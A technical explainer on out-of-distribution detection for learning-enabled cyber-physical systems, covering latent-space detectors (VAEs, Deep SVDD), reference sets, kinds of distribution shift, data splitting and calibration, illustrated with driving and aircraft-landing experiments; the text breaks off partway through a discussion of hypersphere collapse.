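# Out-of-distribution detection for learning-enabled cyber-physical systems using latent representations

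## The control loop, the latent space and the detector

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising, while a system is running, that an input does not come from the distribution that produced the system's training data. Engineers need it for cyber-physical systems, machines such as cars, aircraft and robots in which software senses and controls a physical process. Many of these machines now contain a learning-enabled component, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of hand-written rules. This component is usually a neural network, which returns an answer for any image of the right size, even if its training data contained nothing similar.

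A network's answer to an unfamiliar input can be wrong without looking wrong. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes this problem in networks that forecast traffic movements. The forecasts stay spatially plausible while their accuracy collapses, and the network's uncertainty estimate does not rise. The usual remedy is a separate detector that compares each new input with the training data. Many detectors make this comparison in a latent space, where a short vector of numbers represents the whole image.

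### From camera to brake and back

A camera on a car produces an image. A perception network turns the image into a quantity such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. A controller combines that distance with other measurements, such as the car's own speed, and issues a braking command. The command acts on the plant, which is the control engineering term for the physical thing under control. The car slows, and the camera takes the next image from a new position. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses this loop as a simplified model of all learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, and notes that some designs replace the perception network and the controller with a single end-to-end network that turns images into steering commands. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge,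 Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the same loop into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act.

OOD detection in a control loop differs from OOD detection in a program that sorts photographs because one error can affect later inputs. In a car, a wrong distance estimate leads to the wrong braking force, which changes where the camera will be a moment later. If the network overestimates the distance, the car brakes too gently and ends up closer and faster than it should be, with less room for a later, correct estimate to help. The camera's new viewpoint may also be one that the training data never covered. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about robot arms, which can often get through a brief unfamiliar moment but are likely to compound their errors beyond recovery when several unfamiliar observations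 follow one another.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a model's strong benchmark performance does not establish that the integrated system behaves correctly or fails safely when conditions shift.

### A braking system in the rain

Cai and Koutsoukos built a small example of this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their simulated car has an emergency braking system with two learned parts. A convolutional neural network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead from the camera image, and a controller uses that distance and the car's speed to set the braking force. The researchers trained the controller to stop the car between 1 and 3 m from the obstacle, using reinforcement learning (trial and reward) over 1,000 simulated approaches. Each approach starts at 90 to 100 km/h with a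 stationary car about 100 m ahead. The loop runs 20 times a second.

CARLA's precipitation setting runs from 0 to 100, and the researchers drew it at random between 0 and 20 for the training images. After training on 8,160 such images, the network had an average error of 0.54 m on the training images and 0.56 m on test images. The researchers used these figures to choose the 1 m minimum gap. The system worked under those conditions. In one run, the car began 97.56 m from the obstacle at 96.84 km/h and stopped seven seconds later, 1.98 m short of it.

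Then the researchers made the rain grow heavier during the approach. In one episode, the rain setting passed 20 after two seconds. After that, the network's error climbed to almost 11 m, about twenty times the test error, and the car hit the stationary one.

Rain in this simulator is only a visual effect. It does not make the road slippery or weaken the brakes, so the wrong distance estimates alone account for the crash. The rain was not extreme either, since the researchers' schedule for increasing it could not have taken the setting past 60. A single simulated episode cannot show how often such failures happen, and real rain would also change the road. But the episode does show that a network with good test results can fail badly slightly outside its training conditions. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of $\beta$-VAE*,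 got a similar result in CARLA with a network that steers. The car hit a side wall in rain heavier than its training images showed.

A rain sensor would have caught the braking failure, but nobody can fit a sensor for every condition that might disrupt a network, or even list those conditions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on recognising runways from a landing aircraft, explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* why older safety monitors do not carry over easily to machine learning. Those monitors check measured quantities against expert-written rules. For a vision task there is often no second way to obtain the measurement, and a rule about the activations inside a neural network would mean little to a safety engineer. Researchers have therefore turned to monitors that learn from data what normal inputs look like.

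### What a latent space is

An encoder is a network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers, called the latent vector, and a decoder is a network that rebuilds an image from that vector. In the simplest arrangement, the autoencoder, engineers train the two together so that the rebuilt image matches the original as closely as possible. Because the vector is short, the match can be close only if the vector records what varies most across the training images.

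Imagine two people on the telephone. One has a photograph of a road and fills in a form with thirty blanks; the other has to redraw the road from the form alone. They drew up the form after studying thousands of photographs of single-lane roads, so it has blanks for where the left edge runs, how sharply the road bends and how bright the sky is. A new photograph of a single-lane road survives the trip quite well. A photograph of a fork does not, since the form has nowhere to put the second road. The completed form corresponds to the latent vector, and the latent space is the space of all the ways in which one could complete it. (The blanks in a real latent vector carry no labels, and one number often mixes several properties of the scene.)

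The fork is a real case from Pomerleau's 1992 paper *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, which describes a driving network at Carnegie Mellon University that took a 30 by 32 pixel camera image as input. The network's few internal units had learned to encode the position and orientation of road edges and lane markings. When the vehicle met a fork or a two-lane road, neither of which was in the training drive, the network's reconstruction of the camera image resembled the original much less.

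A detector can therefore check for unfamiliar images by comparing the rebuilt image with the original, or by testing whether the latent vector lies in the same region as the training vectors. Much of the work on cars uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes an input as a probability distribution over latent vectors and decodes samples from that distribution. Designers choose the size of the vector; Cai and Koutsoukos used 1,024 numbers for the braking camera, and Ramakrishna and colleagues used 30.

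One reason not to compare the images pixel by pixel is that pixel distance is a poor measure of how much two scenes differ. Shifting a photograph of a fence slightly sideways changes many pixel values, though the fence is the same. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring a picture makes it look very different but changes the pixel distance only a little. They collected 484,000 human judgements about which distorted image patches looked most alike, and distances between the internal features of trained networks matched those judgements far better than traditional measures did. Untrained networks did much worse, so the learning matters and not just the architecture. The patches were small and the distortions mostly low-level, so this is indirect evidence about driving scenes.

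Probability density computed on raw pixels is no better for detection. This method fits a probability model to the training images and flags any image to which the model assigns a low density. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) studied a family of models that compute this density exactly. A model trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher densities to handwritten digits, which it had never processed, than to clothing. They found that the models mostly learn local regularities, such as neighbouring pixels having similar colours, which hold in nearly every image. Detection improved when they fitted the same kind of model to high-level features from a trained network.

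In the same experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues could still make out the edges of the original picture in the normalizing flow's own latent space. Moving to latent vectors therefore helps only if the encoder keeps the properties of the scene that matter and drops most of the rest, and an encoder can drop the wrong things. Even a good encoder's features may be redundant. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found that latent features predicted driving errors but added nothing measurable to a monitor that already had the system's own outputs.

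Working in the latent space is also more practical. A detector that searched for the nearest training images would have to store the training set in the car, and estimating a density over many thousands of pixel values is hard even without a time limit. With a short vector and a network whose weights already summarize the training set, the detector can finish its computation between two camera frames.

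### The detector, link by link

The encoder turns one frame from the rainy approach into a latent representation. The detector uses this representation to compute a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the less the input resembles the training data. The score might be the distance from the centre of the training vectors, or the error in the rebuilt image.

To interpret a score, engineers need to know how large normal scores get. They therefore compute the same score on a calibration set, which consists of in-distribution data kept out of training. Cai and Koutsoukos collected 2,040 extra images for this purpose. A threshold then separates normal scores from suspicious ones.

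One suspicious frame is weak evidence. During an ordinary approach in the braking experiments, the VAE reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, which briefly disturbed the readings. Most detectors in this line of work therefore accumulate evidence over several frames before they raise an alarm. The alarm must then trigger a fallback, which is the controller or manoeuvre that takes over. In the CARLA system of Ramakrishna and colleagues, software called the decision manager transfers steering from the neural network to the simulator's autopilot. That autopilot does not need the camera because it drives on information hard-coded in the simulator, which a real car would not have.

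Recent work still uses this chain, but with different components. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the purpose-built encoder with a vision foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images. It then models the density of that network's features on ordinary driving images and applies a threshold to the result.

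A detector of this kind has to meet four requirements:

- **Few false alarms.** At 20 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flagged one frame in a thousand would do so 72 times an hour.
- **Few misses.** Ramakrishna and colleagues add that the detector should be sensitive to each condition separately, so that a good average does not conceal blindness to, for example, brightness.
- **A short detection delay**, the time between the first OOD input and the alarm. The braking car covers about 1.3 m per frame at its starting speed, and a delay of one second would use up more than a quarter of the distance to the obstacle.
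- **Low computing cost.** Ramakrishna and colleagues put the typical interval between camera images at 50 to 100 milliseconds and require the detector to finish within it, on the modest hardware that a vehicle carries.

Waiting for more frames reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay, and raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) expresses the trade-off as a single quantity to minimise, the false-positive rate plus λ times the mean detection time, where λ is the weight given to delay. The detection time is averaged only over the failures that the monitor catches, so a monitor that caught one obvious failure early and missed all the others would score well. The miss rate therefore needs a separate check. The paper's own monitor reads signals that the robot's network has already computed, and runs between 5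 and 20,000 times faster than monitors that call on a separate large model.

### Where the field came from

Pomerleau's driving network already had most of the chain. On a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single lane and widened into a two-lane street, the error in the network's reconstruction of the input image had a correlation of 0.92 with its steering error. The vehicle drove faster when the reconstruction matched the input well. With several networks running side by side, the system steered with whichever one reconstructed the current image best, and drove on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour. Pomerleau attributed the success partly to the small network and the narrow range of its training, which is a reason not to expect such a high correlation elsewhere.

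Two years later, Christopher Bishop named the general problem and proposed a procedure for it in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. He identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of error in industrial neural networks, and tested a quantitative measure of novelty on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. Novelty detection, anomaly detection and outlier detection then developed as related literatures, and Hodge and colleagues now treat all three as forms of OOD detection.

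Work on latent spaces for cyber-physical systems began around 2020 at Vanderbilt University and Nanyang Technological University, Singapore, as part of a wider effort to make autonomous machines safer. A March 2020 paper by Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues, *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of $\beta$-VAE*, showed on real driving images that a few latent variables could be used to detect changes in conditions such as weather and time of day. Cai and Koutsoukos, also at Vanderbilt, published the braking experiment the same year, with funding from DARPA. Mobile-robot researchers were still using reconstruction error, one image at a time. The Vanderbilt detector added a statistical calibration of the false-alarm rate and a way to accumulate evidence across a sequence of images.

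Since then, much of the research has moved to robot policies, which are networks that map camera images, and sometimes a spoken or written instruction, directly to the movements of an arm. These policies can often handle unfamiliar scenes, so an alarm at every one would stop the robot needlessly. Römer and colleagues therefore raise an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are highly uncertain. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead use the policy's internal activations to estimate how much of the task remains, and flag the run when the robot falls too far behind the pace of successful demonstrations, without testing whether the images are unfamiliar.

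## Deciding what to flag and choosing the data

An input is out of distribution only relative to a reference, which can be the training distribution, the operational design domain or the model scope. In the braking simulation, a camera frame with the rain setting at 25 is outside the training distribution because the training images stopped at 20. The same frame would be inside the operational design domain if the designers had specified that the car should work in rain up to 40. It would be within the model scope if the network still estimated the distance to within a metre, and an alarm would then be of no use. Engineers therefore have to decide what an alarm should mean before they choose a detector.

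### Three reference sets

The operational design domain is the written set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, under which designers intend a system to work. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a list of parameters with their ranges and a description of how the parameters constrain one another. A car's smallest possible turning radius, for example, depends on its speed. Some ranges are easy to write down, but interactions involving something as complex as weather can be almost impossible to define in advance.

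Their remedy is to derive the domain from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The membership of a new condition x is then

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and x belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. The method works on measured parameters such as speed and altitude. Christensen and colleagues leave neural OOD detectors out of it because a learned detector would need an operational design domain of its own.

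Ordinary sensors can check many of these conditions without analyzing the image. In the runway system of Dario and colleagues, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll more than 10 degrees to either side. Satellite positioning and motion sensors can measure both. The same domain also requires clear daylight and no fog or rain, which those sensors cannot measure.

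The training distribution is harder to define, because engineers have only samples from it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) notes that only the training images unambiguously belong to it. Experimenters therefore usually treat a dataset's own test images as in-distribution and images from elsewhere as OOD, but this leaves many doubtful cases. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) gives the example of a training set that includes dogs, where it is unclear whether a sketch of a dog, or a breed missing from the set, should count as OOD.

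The model scope is the set of inputs on which a given network is accurate enough to be used. Guérin and colleagues define it for classification as the set of all x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the correct one. A distance estimate is never exactly right, so the definition for the braking system would need a tolerance, such as an error of at most 1 m. Each network has its own scope, which changes with retraining. Engineers can check whether an input is in scope only if they know the correct answer for it.

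Hodge and colleagues draw these sets as nested regions. The real world, W, contains the operational design domain, C. C contains M, the part the model covers, and M contains gaps, B, where the model fails because of its structure or its training. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies in C but outside M. B includes a sign that the network never learned because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

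| Input | In the operational design domain? | In the training distribution? | In the model scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese sign, European car | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| Rare European sign | Yes | Barely | Probably not |
| Sign in the training data that the network never learned | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frame with slightly more rain than in training, distance still accurate | Depends on the specification | No | Yes |
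| Training image taken from outside the permitted landing approach | No | Yes | Depends on the network |

The last row shows that real training data do not always lie entirely inside the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 training images of runways against their domain and found that only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside it. They removed the others before training.

The third row is the dangerous one because neither checking the operating conditions nor comparing the input with the training data would catch it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) addresses such cases. From several kilometres away, a runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The paper's monitor rejects an image when the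 network has not found enough runway features in it. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial dataset. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Missing features suggest a wrong answer but don't prove one, so this monitor only approximates the model scope as Guérin and colleagues define it.

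Distance in a latent space is only an indirect measure of whether an input belongs to any of the three sets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested on pictures of dogs. A detector based on the distance between features reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. Encoders trained to reconstruct images have a different objective, but Li and colleagues find that generative models have limitations too. Engineers have to test how well latent distance indicates membership in whichever reference set they choose.

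### Kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y|x), the probability of each answer y given the input x, stays the same. Heavier rain in the braking simulation is an example, because it changes the input but not the distance to the stationary car. The network's predictions may or may not remain accurate under such a shift.

Researchers call the appearance of a new class of object a semantic shift. A sign detector that encounters a type of sign introduced after its training can only choose among the types it was trained on, so its answer will be wrong. Hodge and colleagues point out that a car may need to treat a blurred sign differently from a new one, although both may produce a high score.

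Sensor faults usually count as covariate shifts, since a blurred camera changes the image but not the road. They still deserve a separate entry in an engineer's list of what to flag, because a fallback that waits for conditions to improve can work in a rainstorm but will not work when the camera is faulty.

A detector can find some changes only by examining how one observation follows another. If a car's tyres lose grip, for example, each camera frame can look normal even though the car slows less than it should after each braking command. Other changes are too slow to stand out in one journey, as when a city gradually rebuilds its junctions.

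Comparing inputs with the training data also cannot detect a concept shift, in which p(y|x) changes but p(x) stays the same. For example, if a new traffic law changes what a road marking permits, the camera image is the same as before but the correct action is different. Someone has to track changes in the law and update the system.

Detectors do not reliably distinguish new classes from familiar classes seen under changed conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of detection methods, includes a test in which images with a covariate shift but a familiar class count as in-distribution. Even the method whose AUROC fell least dropped from 72.85% to 66.17%, because detectors tended to flag the shifted but valid images. In a car, such a detector would raise alarms in weather that the network can handle.

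### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

In 2022 most researchers judged a monitor by how well it separated OOD images from in-distribution ones. Guérin and colleagues argued that they should instead count the wrong predictions it rejects. In one of their examples, a network classified 93.7% of a set of small photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they brightened the photographs in three steps. No particular brightness marks the point where the images become OOD. A monitor that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

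For the main experiment, the researchers used three image collections as in-distribution data: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. They paired each collection with nine OOD sets. Three sets held new classes, three held test images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three held adversarial images, with small alterations designed to cause errors. The 27 OOD sets and two network architectures gave 54 scenarios, on which the researchers compared six published monitors.

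They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, since they knew which set each image came from. Even this detector missed errors, because the networks misclassified some of the ordinary test images. In the scenarios with new classes, the median share of errors it caught was below 93%. It did worse on covariate shifts and adversarial images, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

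The 7% depends on the mix of images, and on a road the figure could be far higher. Let π be the fraction of inputs that belong to new classes, where every answer is wrong, and let e be the error rate on familiar inputs. A perfect OOD detector then catches the fraction

π / (π + (1 − π)e)

of all errors. If half the inputs are new and e is 5%, it catches 95% of them. If only 1% are new, it catches 17%.

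The choice of criterion also changed which monitor looked best. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of the networks' errors, but did not lead when the researchers scored the monitors on recognising OOD images. Guérin and colleagues concluded that OOD detection is a proxy for error detection, and that researchers with labelled data do not need a proxy. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown* (2024) adopted their criterion. The experiments used small still pictures and thresholds chosen in hindsight, so the results are weak evidence of how the monitors would perform on a car, but the argument does not depend on them.

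The criterion requires correct answers, which engineers have only for conditions where they have already collected and labelled data. For example, they can measure how often a network fails in fog once they have labelled images of it. They cannot run this test for a condition that nobody foresaw, and unfamiliarity may be the only warning before the network fails.

An experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos illustrates the disagreement. They had a simulated car drive past black lines painted on the road to mislead its steering network. Their detector raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. The other 36 alarms were false if the detector is supposed to predict crashes, but all 105 were correct if it is supposed to flag anything absent from the training data, which contained no such lines. Cai and Koutsoukos left open whether the lines that would cause a crash can be identified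 from the images alone. If a detector cannot distinguish them, it is reasonable to have it raise an alarm for every line.

Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, now use a separate monitor for each reference set. On artificially corrupted runway images, the input monitor caught many errors that the model-scope monitor missed, but it also rejected many usable images. They justify those rejections as a precaution. Hodge and colleagues likewise stress that an OOD input may still be safe, but the safety argument no longer offers any assurance about it.

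It is reasonable to trigger alarms on unfamiliar inputs and use labelled errors to test whether the alarms are useful. Where an ordinary sensor can check whether the system is within its operational design domain, engineers should use that as well.

### What a detector assumes about its training data

Every detector trained on normal data uses that data as its definition of normal. This works only if the data covers the intended conditions, contains no unlabeled anomalies, comes from the same sensors the deployed system uses, and stays current.

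**Coverage** often fails because some conditions are rare or expensive to record. NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark built from recorded drives in four cities, takes 73.9% of its training scenes from Las Vegas and 6.1% from Singapore, the only one of the four with left-hand traffic. A detector trained on it might well flag ordinary driving in Singapore as out-of-distribution. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023) found that detectors inherit the biases of their training sets. Poor coverage causes false alarms that cluster around one kind of place, object or time of day, like the speed-limit sign that set off the braking detector.

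Training data fails on **cleanliness** when it contains unmarked faulty or irrelevant images. The detector learns them as normal and raises no alarm when similar inputs appear later. Because these misses don't appear in the alarm log, engineers have to look for the bad images in the data, for example by inspecting the training images with the highest scores.

Guérin and colleagues tested whether removing misclassified training images improves the Outside-the-Box monitor. Their CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these appeared as outliers that stretched the monitor's boxes. Removing misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision, the share of rejections that were justified, stayed at about 0.68. The gain was small but consistent across the 54 scenarios. This cleaning suits a monitor of the model scope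 but not a detector of the training distribution, because a valid image belongs to that distribution even if the network misclassifies it.

**Sensor consistency** can fail before the first journey, if engineers train on simulated images or on images from a different camera than the one they install. It can also fail later, when a camera mount works loose or a software update changes the image processing. Scores then tend to rise in every kind of scene, often on one vehicle or from one date onwards, which distinguishes a sensor problem from an unfamiliar road.

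**Currency** fails because the world changes after data collection ends. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists a stationary distribution, one that does not change over time, among deep learning's assumptions. When the distribution changes slowly, the alarm rate rises gradually across the whole fleet. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, a loop in which developers send flagged inputs for labelling, retrain the network and redeploy it. Labelling also matters for the detector, because adding every flagged image to the normal data unchecked would train it to stop flagging the kinds of input it had caught.

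### From a list of factors to a data split

The work starts with a list of everything that could change the input or the correct response to it. For the braking system, this would include rain, light, speed, the type of obstacle and the camera. Abbaspour and colleagues add the country and the type of road, and recommend turning such items into measurable requirements for the dataset. Recording these factors with every drive helps, because engineers cannot later separate the data by a condition they did not record.

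Next, engineers set a range for each factor and compare it with the data they have. If the braking system's specification covered rain up to 40, twice the highest setting in its training images, the team would have to collect more images or narrow the specified range. They also need to check combinations of factors, since a dataset can contain plenty of rain and night driving but no rain at night.

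The next step is to split the data into training, calibration and test sets. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a random split by frame puts near-copies of the training images into the other sets. One engineer interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) made this mistake by pooling the images from all vehicles and dividing them 70 to 30 at random. Cai and Koutsoukos also divided the 633 images for their painted-line experiment at random, into 506 for training and 127 for calibration.

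*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) measured how data leakage affects object detection by deliberately leaking images into a clean split. Leaks of 10% and 20% each raised the accuracy scores by more than 12%. If images leak into an OOD detector's calibration set, the calibration images resemble the training images too closely, so their scores are too low. A threshold based on those scores will produce false alarms on the first genuinely new drive.

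Each drive or episode should therefore go entirely into one set. This may not be enough, because two drives can pass the same place. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene. They made a new split by geographic area, which reduced the overlap to 0.2%. They then trained networks on each split and tested them on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The three networks that used cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when trained on the new split, and a baseline without sensors scored 1.5 points lower.

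The network with the largest loss had a gap of 6.9 points where a drive from the old training set had passed the same spot, and 0.7 points elsewhere. On the old split, the networks had scored higher by remembering places. These were planning networks, but an OOD detector's encoder could memorise places in the same way. Dario and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting their images by runway, with 22 runways for training and 5 for validation.

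The same grouping by drive applies to the statistics, because ten thousand frames from ten drives contain much less evidence than ten thousand independent frames would. The dependence between frames also makes exchangeability, which many alarm thresholds assume, less plausible. Poh and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole drives.

Finally, engineers should keep some kinds of shift out of development. *Monitizer* (2024), a tool for designing and evaluating monitors, addresses the problem that a monitor can do well on one kind of OOD input and badly on another. Li and colleagues found a reason for this in the features. When they kept only the feature directions that best revealed one OOD dataset, detection of that dataset improved but detection of others got worse. A team working on the braking system might tune its detector on heavy rain and save fog and low sun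 for the final test. It should run that test sparingly, because once the team adjusts the detector in response to the results, those shifts no longer count as unseen.

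## Training a detector from scratch

After dividing the drives into training, calibration and test sets, engineers can train a detector on the normal images alone. Work on cars from 2020 onwards mainly used three scores, which come from two kinds of network. A VAE gives a reconstruction error and a measure of how far an image's encoding lies from a fixed reference distribution. Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD) gives the distance between an image's encoding and the centre of a sphere. Neither network needs OOD images for training, so training does not guarantee that OOD images will score high.

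### The loss of a variational autoencoder

A VAE models an image x as the result of a random process. A latent vector z comes from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, and the image then comes from a distribution p(x|z) that the decoder computes from z. The prior is usually the standard normal distribution, in which each number in the vector has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. The density of an image under this model is

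p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz.

Training should make p(x) high for the training images. But the integral for p(x) covers every possible latent vector, and almost none of them could have produced a given image. For each image, the encoder narrows the range by computing a distribution q(z|x) over the vectors that plausibly produced it.

Bayes' rule gives p(x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(z|x) for any z. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(z|x), and averaging over vectors drawn from q(z|x) gives

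log p(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

E stands for the average. KL(a ‖ b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(a/b) under a, which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute the last divergence, because p(z|x) depends on the integral. Since it cannot be negative, leaving it out gives a lower bound on log p(x), and training minimises the negative of that bound:

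L(x) = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The expression −E[log p(x|z)] is the reconstruction term. If the decoder's distribution is a normal one with variance 1 around the rebuilt image x̂, then

−log p(x|z) = ½ ‖x − x̂‖² + (M/2) log 2π,

where M is the number of pixel values. The part with M is constant, so training reduces the squared error between the image and its reconstruction. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, chose this form because colour values are continuous, unlike the black and white pixels for which other decoders are better suited.

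The divergence term has an exact formula when the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent number. Under q, the average of log q is −½(log 2π + log σ² + 1), and the average of log p is −½(log 2π + μ² + σ²). Subtracting gives

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²),

and the full term is the sum over all the latent numbers. Without it, the encoder could give every training image its own remote point with almost no spread, and the decoder could memorise the images one by one. The divergence term keeps the encodings close together and broad enough to overlap, so nearby vectors have to decode into similar images. Multiplying this term by a weight β greater than 1 gives the β-VAE, which can help to identify the condition that changed.

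### Reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between an image x and its reconstruction x̂. For each camera frame, Cai and Koutsoukos draw several latent vectors from q(z|x), decode them all and score each reconstruction.

This score works only if the decoder rebuilds training images well and OOD images badly. The loss rewards good reconstruction of training images but doesn't penalize good reconstruction of others, so the difference has to come from the size of the latent vector. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen et al., 2018) points out that an autoencoder without compression would learn to copy any input. With a single latent value, it could do little better than return the average training image. The right size is somewhere in between, and engineers have to choose it without OOD examples.

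A decoder that has learned general rules about edges and smooth surfaces can reconstruct many strange images, particularly simple ones. For example, fog removes detail from a road scene and leaves a smooth grey image that is easy to reconstruct. Ramakrishna and colleagues add that the reconstruction error is less reliable for unusual images near the boundary of the training distribution, where an early warning would be most useful.

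The reconstruction error also weights every pixel equally. Feng and colleagues used images of 120 by 160 pixels, in which an unfamiliar object of 10 by 10 pixels covers about half a percent of the picture. Even if the object is reconstructed very poorly, it may add less to the total error than the leaves on a familiar tree do.

### Divergence from the prior

The divergence term can itself be the score, and it needs only the encoder. For a single latent number with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.9, it is

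½ (0.09 + 0.81 − 1 + 0.21) ≈ 0.06.

With mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, it is

½ (4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) ≈ 2.32.

A detector that flags high values would treat the encoding with mean 2 as the more unusual of the two. That is correct only if training images have encodings near the prior, and many do not. A latent number that encodes where the road bends must take different values for different roads, with a small spread around each value. The divergence, averaged over the training images, is at least as large as the information that the latent number carries about the image. A useful latent number therefore gives typical training images a score well above zero.

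Suppose ordinary road images score about 2.32 on one such number. If the encoder detects none of the features it responds to in an unfamiliar image, it might output a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.9, which gives a score of 0.06. The image would then look more normal than the training images, and a one-sided threshold, which raises an alarm only for high scores, would miss it.

A two-sided threshold, with limits at both ends of the calibration scores, would catch this case. This threshold can still fail when the detector adds up many latent numbers, because an unusually high value in one can offset an unusually low value in another. Comparing the encoding with those of the training images, or replacing the standard normal prior with one fitted to the data, avoids the problem.

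Feng and colleagues reimplemented two earlier VAE detectors, one based on reconstruction error and the other on divergence, and trained both on Synthia, a dataset of simulated driving images. When they added artificial rain to the test images, both detectors had an AUROC below 0.5, so they tended to wrongly score rainy images as more normal than dry ones.

### Distance from the centre of a hypersphere

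Ruff and colleagues objected that autoencoders train for compression and not for detection. Their alternative, Deep SVDD, trains a network φ to map all normal images close to one point, c, in its output space. The loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²,

where n is the number of training images, W stands for all the network's weights, Wₗ for those of layer l, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The score of a new image is its squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². To bring varied images close together, the network has to concentrate on what they have in common. An image without those common features should then land further away.

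A second version of the loss adds a learned radius R and allows some training images to fall outside the sphere. The parameter ν is an upper limit on the fraction of images outside, which is useful if engineers suspect that a few percent of their images are faulty.

The loss also has a useless solution. A network that maps every possible image to c brings the distance term to zero, and its score is then zero for everything. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse and prove that three design choices allow it:

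- **A learned centre.** If all the weights are zero, the network gives the same output for every image. When training can also move c, it can place c at that output, and the whole loss becomes zero.
- **Bias terms.** A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its weighted inputs. If the layer's weights are zero, only the constant remains, and later layers can turn it into c. Fixing the centre in advance does not prevent this.
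- **Bounded activation functions.** A sigmoid unit, for example, levels off at 1 for large inputs. If some feature is positive in every image, a large enough weight on it keeps the unit near 1 all the time, and the unit then acts as a bias.

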